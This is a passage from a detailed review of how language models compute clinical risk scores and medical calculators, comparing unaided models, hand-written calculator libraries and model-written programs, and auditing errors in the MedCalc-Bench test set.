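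The clinicians' 0.52 comes from three family doctors, three internists and two cardiologists who classified the notes. Their individual kappas ranged from 0.15 to 0.93, so the best of them did better than any unaided model. None of the eight placed a patient two categories off, whereas six of the models did so at least once. The confidence intervals for the clinicians (0.28 to 0.67) and GPT-4o (0.44 to 0.84) overlap considerably. Ferreira Santos and colleagues do not report whether the clinicians could use a SCORE2 calculator. The clinicians' 0.52 is not comparable with the spreadsheet's 0.85 to 0.90, because the spreadsheet result covers only 20 of the 30 notes and a fair comparison would require giving the doctors the spreadsheet too.

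The notes were also short and clean. Roeschl and colleagues point out that earlier work on language models with calculators used invented cases or concise case reports, which lack the noise of a discharge letter several pages long. A calculator looks most useful in such tests, because the model can easily extract the values it needs and most of the remaining errors are ones a calculator can prevent.

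### Newer models without a calculator

GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, and a current unaided model would probably make fewer mistakes on the same tasks. In *Clinical Risk Computation by Large Language Models Using Validated Risk Scores*, two fairly simple models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed almost perfectly with the reference values on most of the five risk scores tested, using 100 computer-generated notes.

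But newer models do not always calculate better. In the SCORE2 study, GPT-5 had a kappa of 0.68, no better than the older GPT-4o. Training a model for the task does not make the calculator unnecessary either. Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on MedCalc-Bench examples, and it answered 69.5% of the test cases correctly without a calculator, compared with 86.7% for their full system. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), which covers ten recent systems, the highest score for clinical calculation was 0.624, achieved by OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence is a medical search service, so its score does not isolate what a model can do by itself.

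Heston and Hwang (2026) report the most detailed recent test in *Agreement Between a Large Language Model and the Revised Geneva Score*. The revised Geneva score estimates the chance of a blood clot in the lung from eight findings, such as age, heart rate and recent surgery. Each finding is worth 1 to 5 points, and the total puts the patient at low (0 to 3), intermediate (4 to 10) or high risk (11 or more). Only 384 combinations of findings are possible, so the researchers could test every one.

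They first listed the findings for Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, without naming the score, and asked how many points each should get. It gave the published values in all 20 attempts. Then they described each of the 384 patients and asked for one word: low, intermediate or high. They ran the whole set twice with each of two wordings. One wording listed every finding as present or absent, and the other listed only those present and added that everything else was absent.

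| | Present and absent findings listed | Only present findings listed |
|---|---|---|
| Same category as the score | 41.7% | 62.6% |
| High-risk patients called low risk | 24.2% | 1.4% |
| Correct total, where the model stated one | 52.8% (104 of 197) | 91.8% (89 of 97) |

The first two rows overstate the calculation errors, because nobody had told the model to use the Geneva score and a one-word answer leaves no room to write out the addition. The last row is better evidence because it covers answers in which the model ignored the one-word limit, named a Geneva score and wrote out a total. Almost half the totals were still wrong when the description included the absent findings, although the model knew every point value and only had to add small whole numbers. A few of those totals fit a simplified version of the score, but most do not.

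Some answers were inconsistent in a way that no choice of points can explain. Heston and Hwang compared pairs of patients in which one had all the other's findings and at least one more. In 2% to 3% of these pairs, the model put the patient with more findings in a lower risk category. The model also put about a quarter of the patients in different categories on the two runs of the same wording.

Doctors often note absent findings because they help to rule out a diagnosis, as "no leg swelling" does for a clot. The wording that caused more errors is therefore probably closer to real notes. In a program, an absent finding adds zero to the score, provided the model has read the negation correctly.

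## Comparisons of hand-written calculators with code written by a model

A programmer can write the calculators by hand, or a language model can write them, either once for all patients or separately for each one. Writing them by hand is slow, and a system has to abstain when nobody has written the calculator it needs. A model can try to write any calculator, but its code may contain errors that nobody has checked for.

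### A new program for every patient

Ocampo Osorio and colleagues tested a method they call Program-Solve, in which a model writes a program for each patient and an interpreter runs it. They compared it with the same model doing the arithmetic in text, using all 1,100 cases of MedCalc-Bench Verified, 20 for each of 55 calculators. Both methods received the whole note, the text of the formula and the correct inputs, and differed only in how the result was calculated.

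| Model | Arithmetic in text | Program-Solve | Difference in points (95% interval) | Program gave no valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 75.3% | +3.3 (−3.5 to 10.4) | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 83.5% | 90.5% | +7.1 (0.5 to 14.6) | 0.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 39.1% | 31.4% | −7.6 (−16.4 to 1.4) | 31.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 53.0% | 57.1% | +4.2 (−3.6 to 12.2) | 15.9% |

The labels 7B and 32B give a model's size in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The intervals are wide because the team resampled whole calculators instead of single cases. A model that gets a formula wrong tends to fail most of that calculator's 20 cases, so for the two Qwen models the 1,100 cases are only as informative as 120 to 190 unrelated ones. If the team had treated every case as unrelated, the 7B model's interval would have been 0.5 to 6.1, and its small advantage would have looked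 established.

Only the 32B model's interval excludes zero, and that result depends on the four calculators whose formulas a guideline has since replaced. On their 80 cases, the model scored 90.0% with code and 36.5% in text. Those cases account for 3.9 points of the 7.1-point difference (53.5 × 80 / 1,100). Without them, the difference falls to 3.4 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 9.8. The age of the formulas probably doesn't explain the large gap on these cases, because three of the four formulas involve powers, logarithms or exponentials, and *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* lists powers and logarithms of decimals as a frequent source of slips when a model calculates in text. For simpler formulas, there is only weak evidence that code helps a model that has the right formula and inputs.

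Mistral did worse with code because nearly a third of its programs gave no valid answer, most often because of an error that stopped the program. Training can change that. In *Improving Medical Calculation of LLMs with Embedded Coding*, Ming, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained small models on MedCalc-Bench examples rewritten as scripts. Mistral-7B answered 57.9% of the test questions correctly when trained this way, compared with 37.3% when trained to give the answer directly. For LLaMA3-8B the figures were 54.4% and 33.4%. The interpreter may not account for all of the improvement, because the training scripts also stated each formula in a comment.

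A script that contains both the formula and the patient's values can also have errors in either. In one example from Ming and colleagues, the note describes a 73-year-old white man, while the script sets the age to 49 and the race to Black. The script's arithmetic gives a kidney function of 6.3, but the result printed below it is 49.7, so the example may mistakenly combine several cases. Either way, a script with another patient's values would run without an error message.

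The models made this kind of mistake even when the prompt contained the correct formula and inputs. For each Qwen model, an annotator working with Ocampo Osorio and colleagues examined a sample of 60 programs that ran but gave a wrong answer. The most common fault was a wrong variable or unit (46 of 60 for the 7B model and 32 of 60 for the 32B model), typically because the program converted a value that was already in the right unit. Most of the rest took the wrong branch, for example by giving the points for the neighbouring row of a scoring table. Only 5 of the 7B model's programs and 4 of the 32B model's mistranslated the formula.

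Such mistakes don't crash the program, so the interpreter doesn't report them. The team also tried a harder version of the task in which the model had to recall the formula and extract the inputs itself. Showing the 7B model its error message and letting it try again barely changed its accuracy on the cases tested (39.7% before, 39.8% after). Having it write five programs and taking the most common answer raised accuracy to 43.5%.

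### What the hand-written library adds

The 22 hand-written calculators in the same study cover laboratory values, body measurements and dates. The team describes the selection as opportunistic. It includes no point scores, so it leaves out the calculators whose inputs are hardest to extract, such as HEART, which requires a model to judge how suspicious a patient's history sounds.

With the correct inputs, the library was right in all 440 cases it covered, while Program-Solve was right in 84.2% of them with the 7B model and 98.6% with the 32B model. The library's perfect score shows that it agrees with MedCalc-Bench, whose own calculators produced the reference answers, but does not prove that the formulas suit today's patients. When the 7B and 32B models had to extract the inputs, the library was still right in 97.1% and 97.5% of the cases, respectively. It gave wrong answers in only 1.4%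 and 0.5%, and abstained in the rest because the extraction was invalid.

The library abstained on the other 660 cases. The next table shows results for all 1,100 cases when the model has to find the inputs itself. The model that writes its own program also has to recall the formula.

| Model and method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, library | 38.8% | 0.6% | 60.6% |
| 7B, own program | 28.0% | 58.5% | 13.5% |
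| 32B, library | 39.0% | 0.2% | 60.8% |
| 32B, own program | 44.7% | 52.6% | 2.7% |

The 32B model's final-answer accuracy is slightly higher with its own programs than with the library, although the interval for the difference includes zero. However, its programs give a wrong answer in more than half of all cases, while the library almost never does. Ranking by accuracy counts an abstention and a wrong dose as the same failure.

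The comparison puts the model-written programs at a disadvantage, because the library contains the formulas and the model has to recall them. The study did not test a model that receives the formula but extracts the inputs itself. A real system would most likely work this way, since looking up a formula is easy. The 32B model's accuracy in that arrangement should lie between 44.7% and 90.5%, which is too wide a range to plan with.

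Ocampo Osorio and colleagues also combined the two methods, using the library where it had a calculator and Program-Solve elsewhere. With correct inputs, this raised the 7B model's score from 75.3% to 81.6%. The 32B model's score rose only from 90.5% to 91.1%, because its own programs were already nearly perfect on the cases that the library covers.

### Running code that nobody has read

Running model-written code is a security risk even if the formula is right. An unrestricted program could read files, send patient data elsewhere or use up a server's memory. The model might write such code by mistake, or because someone planted instructions in text it reads.

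The interpreter that Ocampo Osorio and colleagues built blocks most of what Python can do. It starts a fresh process for each program and first checks the code without running it. Programs may import only the standard modules for mathematics, dates, times and calendars. The check rejects any attempt to open a file or to build and run further code from text. A program that passes gets 256 MB of memory, five seconds and at most 100,000 executed lines, and the system reads only the value it returns. The check rejected only 47 of 5,500 programs from the 7B model and 5 of 5,500 from the 32B model.

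The team calls the interpreter "restricted" but "no sandbox". A sandbox would use the operating system to isolate the program, for example with a container (a separate environment with its own files) or a filter on the requests it can make to the system. Without one, a program that got past the Python checks would have the same access as the process it runs in. The study measured accuracy and did not test the interpreter against an attacker. A hospital would need the stronger isolation before running such programs where they could reach patient records.

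Writing the code in advance avoids most of this risk. In Zhong and colleagues' system, the model reads the patient's note and sends only a filled-in form to a stored program. The model can enter a wrong value, but it can't change what the program does, and a programmer can read all 55 programs before the system is used. *AgentMD* also uses fixed calculators, but GPT-4 writes a short Python script for each patient to call them, so the system still needs a protected interpreter.

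### Code written once and tested on eight examples

To test such stored programs, Zhong and colleagues had several models write all 55. They ran the programs with the reference inputs, then with the inputs that their trained Qwen3-8B model had extracted.

| Author of the programs | Right with reference inputs | Right with extracted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, without web search or repair | 74.5% | 73.3% |
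| Qwen3.5-Plus, with both | 84.5% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, with both | 89.0% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5, with both | 94.9% | 86.7% |

None of the programs in the first row crashed, but they returned a wrong answer in a quarter of the cases. Looking up the rule on the web and repairing the program against eight solved examples raised the final accuracy by 13.5 points. The experiment does not separate the effects of these two steps. Some of the gain may come from learning MedCalc-Bench's conventions, such as how it rounds or formats an answer, because the repair step compares each program with the benchmark's own answers.

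The team then removed other parts of the system one at a time, keeping the best programs where it used programs at all:

- Without the programs, the trained Qwen3-8B model answered 69.5% of the cases correctly, a loss of 17.3 points.
- Without the form and the worked examples in the extraction prompt, accuracy was 79.2%.
- With an untrained Qwen3-8B model doing the extraction, accuracy was 83.7%.

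An untrained small model with good programs scored 14 points higher than a trained one without them. Training the extractor on the benchmark's 10,538 training examples added only three more points.

The team traced 80 of the full system's 146 wrong answers to extraction errors, like the overlooked cholesterol drug in the HEART score, and the other 66 to the generated programs. Program errors were most common in steroid conversions and gestational age estimates, where the inputs are easy to find but the rules for dates and rounding are complicated.

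The count of 66 probably includes some faults outside the programs. With reference inputs, the programs gave a wrong answer in only 56 cases, so at least ten of the 66 had another cause. A likely one is the form of the extracted values, since the system can pass on a correct value in a format or unit that the program handles badly.

### The steroid error step by step

The steroid program mistakes hydrocortisone for cortisone because it finds the shorter name inside the longer one. Doctors treat 20 mg of hydrocortisone, 25 mg of cortisone and 0.75 mg of dexamethasone as equivalent, so the program gets the wrong dexamethasone dose for 162.935 mg of oral hydrocortisone:

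Program: 162.935 × 0.75 / 25 = 4.89 mg

Correct: 162.935 × 0.75 / 20 = 6.11 mg

The program divides by 25 instead of 20, so its dose is exactly 20% too low. The benchmark's reference answer of 6.029 mg is also wrong, since the correct dose is 6.11 mg. The exact conversion factor is 0.75 / 20 = 0.0375, and shortening it to 0.037 gives 162.935 × 0.037 = 6.029. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* lists rounding in the middle of steroid conversions among the errors in the benchmark's own code. The test would still accept the correct dose, which is within its 5% tolerance.

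Eight random examples can easily miss a fault like this. If a fraction p of patients needs a certain branch of the program, the chance that none of the eight examples uses it is

(1 − p)⁸

If one patient in ten needs a particular branch, the chance that eight random examples all miss it is 0.9⁸, or 43%. A developer would need 29 random examples to have a 95% chance of including such a patient at least once. Far fewer are needed if the developer chooses the examples. The table of equivalent doses has eight entries, so eight tests, one for each drug, would have covered it.

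The repair is also simple, since the program can look for the longer name first, or compare whole names, and every later patient gets the right dose. If the model wrote a new program for each patient, the same slip could appear in some programs and not others, and fixing it in one would not prevent it in later ones.

### Strong models with only a Python interpreter

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86.24% on MedCalc-Bench Verified without a calculator library, almost equal to Zhong and colleagues' 86.73%. They list this result, which comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.6 each note and question along with a Python interpreter, told it to write and run code, and averaged the results of five runs. Anthropic does not mention any formulas in the prompt, so the model apparently relied on its memory for them. The larger Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.24%.

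The difference of 0.49 points is about five of 1,100 cases, and the Chinese team does not claim an advantage. On this test, a strong general model with an interpreter was as accurate as a purpose-built library with a small model reading the notes. But the systems differ in both the model and the calculation code. Sonnet 4.6 is much better at reading notes than Qwen3-8B, and the stored programs reach 94.9% accuracy when the inputs are right. Combining a strong model with those programs might work better than either system, but neither team tested this.

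A stronger model does even better when it has the formula. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* reports a test of GPT-5.2-Thinking with the calculator's specification in the prompt and access to search and other tools. Krohn-Grimberghe ran it only on the 198 cases that a cheaper model, GLM-4.6V, had failed under the same open-book prompting, to see how many of those failures came from the model and how many from faults in the test set. GPT-5.2-Thinking solved 140 of them. If it would also have solved the 902 cases that the cheaper model got right, its accuracy would be

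(902 + 140) / 1,100 = 94.7%

Counting another 29 cases with a faulty or ambiguous reference answer as correct raises the estimate to 97.4%. The estimate is an extrapolation, since a stronger model can fail a case that a weaker one solved.

The specifications in that experiment were the Python calculators from the MedCalc-Bench repository, including their comments. A person had therefore already written each calculator, and the model read the code in its prompt instead of calling it. The result is good evidence that a strong model can apply a calculator included in its prompt, but little evidence of how the same model would do with a rare score that nobody has written down in a usable form.

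Strong models no longer seem to need a dedicated library to score well on these 55 common calculators. The remaining reasons to use one are practical. A hospital can approve a single version of a formula and know that the system uses it for every patient. A small model can also extract the inputs on local hardware, so the notes don't have to leave the hospital. The system of Zhong and colleagues took 2.6 seconds per patient on two consumer graphics cards.

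### Libraries that a model builds by itself

Hand-written libraries usually contain at most a few dozen calculators. *AgentMD* built a much larger one from PubMed, the main index of medical papers. A search for risk scores returned 339,952 articles from 2000 to 2023. GPT-3.5 read the abstracts and picked out 33,033 that seemed to describe a new score, and GPT-4 drafted 24,190 calculators from them. GPT-4 then checked each draft against its abstract on six points, such as whether the parameters matched, and only 2,164 drafts passed them all.

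Three annotators examined 100 of these calculators, half of them the most cited and half chosen at random. They rated the calculation logic as correct in 87.6% and the interpretation of the result in 89.0%. If the sample is representative, about 270 of the 2,164 calculators have faulty or incomplete logic. An annotator also independently worked out 500 results from inputs that GPT-4 had made up, and the system's results matched in 91.6% of cases. Agreement fell to 84.0% on 100 harder sets of inputs, many of them close to a decision boundary, where a small error can change a patient's treatment.

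The annotators found no online version for 96% of the randomly chosen calculators. This makes such a library useful to doctors, who can't get those scores anywhere else, but it also makes the library difficult to check. A tester can compare the scores only with the abstract, which may leave out a definition or a coefficient that the full paper gives.

GPT-4's score of 87.7% on RiskQA does not settle whether the library is reliable, because the team built the 350 multiple-choice questions only from calculators that the annotators had already found correct. No question was designed for a faulty one. GPT-4 chose the intended calculator in 82.3% of the questions, so in at least 5% it must have reached the right option another way, which is easier with few options. The calculators still clearly helped, as the older GPT-3.5 scored 54.6% with the library, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4 without it.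 On hospital notes, missing values caused further errors.

In *LABFACTORY*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had an agent, Claude Opus 5, build a complete extract-and-compute system with 55 calculators from a description of the task. The agent also wrote code to convert units and to find the passages in a note that support each input. The work took about 12 hours and 48.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). In the study by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 needed about 600,000 tokens to write and repair its 55 programs, although that figure does not include the extraction system.

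A separate computer then ran the finished system on 1,100 notes, using Claude Opus 5 for extraction. A judge model accepted 94.45% of the answers, but only 87.55% matched the reference answer as text, a difference of 76 cases. Neither measure is the benchmark's usual rule, so these numbers can't be used to rank the system against the others.

The result also comes from a favourable selection, since Wu and colleagues report only builds that beat a target set in advance. They do not give the share that failed, and they did not record how Claude Opus 5 does on these notes without the calculators. They did record a plain model's score on five other medical and chemistry tests, and it already beat the target on all five. The builder also had internet access, and they do not rule out that public material it used overlaps with the test cases. The experiment shows that an agent can produce a working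 library in half a day, but not how much the library contributed to the result.

### Coverage, upkeep and abstention

Formulas still need maintenance when a model writes the code. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues checked the 55 formula texts they had been giving their models and found that 28 were wrong or incomplete. Ten of them could not reproduce the benchmark's answer. For example, the text for correcting a sodium level in patients with high blood sugar used a factor of 0.016, while the benchmark uses 0.024. Both factors have support in the literature, so an interpreter could not have detected the mismatch. The team corrected the texts and reran the affected tests.

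Someone has to do this work in every design, but the designs differ in how hard they are to update afterwards. In a hand-written library, a programmer changes a few lines and reruns the tests. A stored model-written program needs the same review, even if a model makes the change. With per-patient programs, an editor corrects the formula text and has to rely on the model to translate it correctly each time. A model that learned its formulas in training, like those of Ming and colleagues, may need retraining when a guideline changes. Hand-written code can also be wrong. An audit found more than 20 errors in the MedCalc-Bench calculators, which were written by people.

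Whether to fill the gaps in a library with model-written programs depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −k. Answering is then better than abstaining if

share right > k × share wrong

On the 660 cases outside the hand-written library, the 32B model with the formula and correct inputs was right in 85.1% and wrong in 14.6%. Answering is therefore better than abstaining as long as a wrong answer does less than 5.8 times as much harm as a right one does good. For the 7B model, the limit is 2.7. When the 32B model had to recall the formula and extract the inputs, it was right in 36.1% and wrong in 60.2%. This lowers the limit to 0.6, so abstaining is better even if a wrong answer does somewhat less harm than a right one does good.

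For a drug dose, the harm of a wrong answer can easily exceed those limits. An abstention does little harm by comparison, because the doctor can open MDCalc and type in the values. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues recommend a verified library where one exists, a model-written program where it doesn't, and abstention where neither is trustworthy. Cases in the last group are hard to recognise, because most of the wrong programs in their study ran normally and returned a plausible number.

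Adding calculators to the library is the safer way to reduce abstentions. The 22 calculators cover 40% of the benchmark only because the benchmark has the same number of cases for each calculator. Doctors use some calculators far more than others, so a hospital that started with the ones it uses most could probably cover a larger share of its requests with 22 programs.

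## Audits of the main test set

Most of the percentages so far come from MedCalc-Bench or its corrected "Verified" version. A model scores well by agreeing with the test set's reference values, and auditors have found that many of those values are wrong.

### Where the reference values come from

Khandekar and colleagues took the patient notes from case reports in PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers. According to *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, GPT-3.5 matched the notes to suitable calculators, GPT-4 extracted the inputs, and hand-written Python scripts computed the answers. The reference values themselves therefore came from an extract-and-compute system, although the team also reviewed the 1,047 test cases by hand.

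The 5% tolerance applies only to decimal answers, and point scores and dates have to match exactly. In 2024 the leading model, GPT-4, scored 50.9% with one worked example in the prompt.

MedCalc-Bench has changed several times since. Versions 1.1 and 1.2 came out in November 2025, and a version called "Verified" followed in December. Version 1.2 has 1,100 test cases, and about 70% of the original cases and annotations have been replaced. Two scores reported for "MedCalc-Bench" may therefore be based on largely different questions.

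### Wrong answers in the answer key

The same paper reports an audit of the original test set by a team at Stanford. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model with web search and Python, worked out each answer five times from the note and the question, without seeing the original answer. The team normally accepted a new answer only if at least four runs agreed. The model could also reply that the note did not contain enough information.

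The runs agreed on 887 of the 1,047 cases. In 220 of these, the new answer differed from the original by more than 5%, and in another 66 the model labeled the question unanswerable. The team therefore estimates that at least 27% of the original answers (286 of 1,047) are probably wrong or impossible to compute.

Two of the cases show how such errors arise:

- GPT-4 had read a hemoglobin of 17.1 g/dL as the patient's albumin, a different blood protein. No living person has an albumin that high, and the note gave no albumin value at all. The script accepted the number and returned an anion gap (a measure of acid in the blood) of −2.75.
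- Another question asked for a sodium level corrected for high blood sugar. The patient's blood sugar was 33 mg/dL, which is dangerously low, so the correction made no sense. The script applied it anyway.

The scripts did the arithmetic correctly both times. The errors came from the extraction and from the choice of calculator.

Three doctors on the team then recomputed 50 of the most disputed cases, in most of them without seeing either answer. The new answers agreed with the doctors in 37 cases (74%) and the original ones in 10 (20%). The team picked these cases for their large disagreements, so the 20% does not describe the whole test set. If the original answers were wrong in 80% of all 286 flagged cases, about 229 answers would be wrong, or 22% of the test set. The "at least 27%" therefore also depends on errors among the unflagged cases, including the 160 on which the runs could not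 agree. Such errors are likely, but the doctors did not check for them.

The doctors also disagreed with 13 of the new answers. Some questions have no single right answer, often because a note covers several weeks and the question doesn't say which day to score. The answers to others depend on which guideline applies. For example, doctors compare opioid doses by converting them to an equivalent dose of morphine. Under older guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, they multiplied methadone doses above 60 mg a day by 12, but under the current guidance they multiply by 4.7. A daily dose of 80 mg is therefore equivalent to 960 mg of morphine under the older guidance and 376 mg under the current guidance.

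Wang and colleagues had already removed 108 of the original test cases (10.3%) before their own experiments, after a clinician checked every case that looked doubtful. They dropped four calculators completely. The script for the Caprini score, which estimates the risk of blood clots, gave every woman a point meant for pregnancy and a few related conditions. The question for one heart-rhythm measure asked for seconds, but the answer was in milliseconds. About 45 other cases had negative answers and reversed limits for the accepted range, such as a lower limit of −4 and an upper limit of −5, so every model failed them because no number could satisfy both limits.

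### Errors in the hand-written calculators

In *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, Krohn-Grimberghe checked the code of all 55 calculators against the original publications, MDCalc or guidelines. He used several language models to help review the code, and found and fixed more than 20 errors.

| Calculator | Error in the code | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Charlson index of other illnesses | The name of an input is misspelt as "liver_diease" | No points for liver disease |
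| APACHE II, a score for intensive care | Two parts of the program use different names for one input | No points for severe chronic illness |
| Morphine equivalents | Factor for fentanyl patches is 0.13 instead of 2.4 | Result about 18 times too low |
| CKD-EPI kidney equation | Constant for men is 0.7 instead of 0.9 | Up to 26% too low |
| Glasgow-Blatchford bleeding score | A urea value of exactly 70 gets 4 points instead of 6 | Wrong only at that value |

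(The sizes of the fentanyl and kidney errors follow from the published formulas.)

The Charlson error is the clearest example of how hand-written code can fail. The program looks up liver disease under the misspelt name, finds nothing and treats the disease as absent. Mild liver disease should add 1 point and more severe disease 3, but every patient with liver disease gets 0. The program doesn't crash and its total looks plausible, but a single test on a patient with liver disease would have exposed the error. A research team, not a language model, wrote the script for a published benchmark. Like GPT-5.5's steroid program, it was wrong every time the faulty code applied.

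Such an error can also spread. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 repair its programs until they matched solved examples from the benchmark. If the examples come from a faulty script, the repair step can turn a correct program into a wrong one.

Some of the 20 listed errors are not plain bugs. Krohn-Grimberghe includes the liver score MELD-Na, for example, because a newer version exists. The misspelt names and wrong factors are less debatable. Some of the faults remain in the "Verified" version. GPT-5.2-Thinking failed 58 cases in that version, and Krohn-Grimberghe attributed 19 of the failures to the reference answers or the grading, including 10 to the APACHE II error.

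### Scores of newer models

The wrong answers lower the scores of good models. In February 2026, the Stanford team tested four frontier models with web search and Python on the 887 cases. The models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original answers, and 16 to 23 points higher against the corrected ones.

That gap may be somewhat too large. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced nearly all the corrected answers using the same kinds of tools as the tested models, so it may share some mistakes and conventions with them. If Gemini and the tested models all take a scoring rule from the same web page, their answers will agree even when a doctor would object.

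Scores without tools are much lower. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. The average score on MedCalc-Bench was 43.9%, although many of the models were small.

| Model | Version | Help | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2024) | Original | One worked example | 50.9% |
| Average of 61 models | 1,100 cases | None | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Verified | None | 34.8% |
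| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Original | Python | 50.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.2 | Python | 65.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Original | Python | 62.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2 | Python | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Verified | Python | 86.2% |

The 34.8% was the best result for plain prompting on a Stanford leaderboard, according to Krohn-Grimberghe. Oddly, the average of 61 models is higher. Differences in the prompts and in how each group reads the answers probably matter as much as the models do.

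Scores also depend on the version of the test set. The Stanford team ran both Claude 4.5 models on two versions with the same settings, and Sonnet 4.5 gained 18 points from the change of version alone. Anthropic had published 54.4% for Sonnet 4.5 in January 2026 without naming the version, and the team concluded that it was probably the original. Most of the 32-point gap between that figure and the 86.2% for Sonnet 4.6 therefore probably comes from the test set. Models released since then have little room left to improve on a test with this many doubtful answers.

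### Formula or calculator?

Krohn-Grimberghe's experiment with open-book prompting suggests that a calculator helps mostly by supplying the formula, not by doing exact arithmetic. He added each calculator's formula or scoring table to the prompt, with a list of the inputs and their units. The accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, then rose from 51.9% to 81.5% on the 1,100 Verified cases. Its successor, GLM-4.7, rose from 36.0% to 85.5% on a sample of 275 cases. Detailed instructions on which hospital visit to read and how to proceed made little further difference.

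The baseline for GLM-4.6V is not a clean test of a model without tools, because both models had access to Python, although nobody told them to use it. Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that GLM-4.6V sometimes did, because it beat its successor by 16 points without the formula. If so, the 81.5% may also include some calculations in Python. The case for the formula would still hold, since the model gained 30 points from it even when it could already calculate exactly.

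The specifications were the benchmark's own scripts, so they also gave the model the version of each formula that the answer key uses and the steps at which it rounds. Without them, a model that used a different but equally valid version would lose marks. Some of the 30 points therefore come from following the benchmark's conventions, which have little to do with medicine. This help is realistic, because a hospital would also have to specify which version it uses, but a higher score with it doesn't mean that the model couldn't produce a valid formula on its own.

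Studies of calculators usually change the formula and the arithmetic together, as with the SCORE2 spreadsheet. When researchers have separated the two on MedCalc-Bench, the formula has mattered more. Wang and colleagues found that scores fell by 39 points without the formula and by 12 without code execution. When Ocampo Osorio and colleagues supplied both the formula and the correct inputs, letting the two Qwen models write code added only 3 to 7 points.

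Exact arithmetic still helps with powers and logarithms. Without tools, GLM-4.7 calculated 0.9938⁵³, the age term of the CKD-EPI equation for a 53-year-old, as 0.7246 instead of 0.7192. This 0.7% error is harmless alone, but several such errors in one formula can add up to more than 5%.

A hospital could therefore get much of the measured accuracy by putting the right formula in the prompt. Krohn-Grimberghe estimated, without a full run, that GPT-5.2-Thinking could reach 95% to 97% this way. But with open-book prompting the model still produces the number, so the same inputs may give different results.

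### Training the formulas into the model

Training can also teach a model the formulas, so that it needs neither a calculator nor a longer prompt. The Stanford team used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on questions and gets a reward for good answers. Qwen3-8B answered each training question eight times. An answer that matched the reference value earned 1, and a wrong answer in a readable format earned 0.1. The training then made each answer more or less likely according to

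advantage = reward − average reward of the eight answers

If two of the eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.325. The right answers have an advantage of +0.675 and become more likely, while the wrong ones have an advantage of −0.225 and become less likely. If the reference value is wrong, the same rule makes correct answers less likely.

To measure that effect, the team trained two copies of the model on the same 4,593 questions, one with the original answers and one with the corrected ones. Both started at 28% on the 50 cases that the doctors had solved. The copy trained on the original answers reached 38.4%, and the copy trained on the corrected answers reached 51.9%. On the 887 test cases, graded against the corrected answers, they scored 62.6% and 71.4%, respectively. The advantage shrank to 1 to 2 points on the Verified version. The larger gaps are partly due to similar conventions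 in the training and test answers, but the results on the doctors' cases show that the corrected answers also made the model more accurate.

MedCalc-R1 is the best-known attempt of this kind. Krohn-Grimberghe's list of published results gives its score as 73.95% when built on DeepSeek-R1 and 51.34% for a version with 3 billion parameters. The list also includes o1-mini as a model trained in the same way, but an outside team could not have done this because OpenAI has not released the model's weights. The DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini entries may both be untrained models that the MedCalc-R1 team used for comparison, so the larger figure needs caution. The team withdrew the paper from a conference after reviewers questioned its novelty and impact.

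Training is a weaker alternative to fixed code than open-book prompting. Zhong and colleagues' trained Qwen3-8B scored 69.5% without a calculator, well below what GLM-4.6V achieved with only the formula added to its prompt. Also, nobody can inspect the trained model to see which version of the formula it learned.

### Scoring every step

All the scores above depend on the final answer alone. Wang and colleagues scored the formula, the extracted values, the arithmetic and the final answer. DeepSeek, another language model, judged each step, comparing most of them with a reference. An answer with two decimal places had to be within 0.005, instead of the usual 5% tolerance. This step-by-step scoring lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 62.7% to 43.6%.

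One case shows what the usual scoring can miss. A patient had a sodium of 127 and a blood sugar of 527, and the question asked for the corrected sodium by a formula from 1999:

Correct: 127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.25

Model: 127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.43

The model used the factor from an older formula and did not subtract 100. The two mistakes partly cancelled out, and the benchmark accepts any answer from 130.4 to 144.1. That range is wider than the normal range for sodium, about 135 to 145, so a 5% tolerance hardly tests the formula for this calculator.

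The 43.6% is approximate because the judge makes mistakes. On 46 questions, it agreed with medical experts on 90.2% of the formula steps but only 78.3% of the extraction steps. The experts agreed with each other on 84.8% of each type of step.

Wang and colleagues then built MedRaC, a pipeline that requires no training. It first searches a collection of MDCalc formulas for those closest in meaning to the question and adds them to the prompt. The model then extracts the values and writes a Python program, which an interpreter runs. MedRaC therefore combines open-book prompting with a model-written program for each case. When the team enlarged the collection from 55 formulas to 785, the right formula was still always among the top two results. However, the questions usually name the calculator, which makes the search easier than it would be for a doctor's open question.

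The team compared MedRaC with plain reasoning in text and with a prompt containing one worked example for the same calculator. The table shows the share of cases in which every step was right.

| Model and type of calculator | Reasoning in text | One worked example | MedRaC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, equations | 8.3% | 21.0% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, point scores | 6.8% | 25.1% | 31.3% |
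| Qwen3-14B, equations | 43.4% | 67.1% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, point scores | 26.6% | 60.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o, equations | 43.9% | 54.2% | 64.4% |
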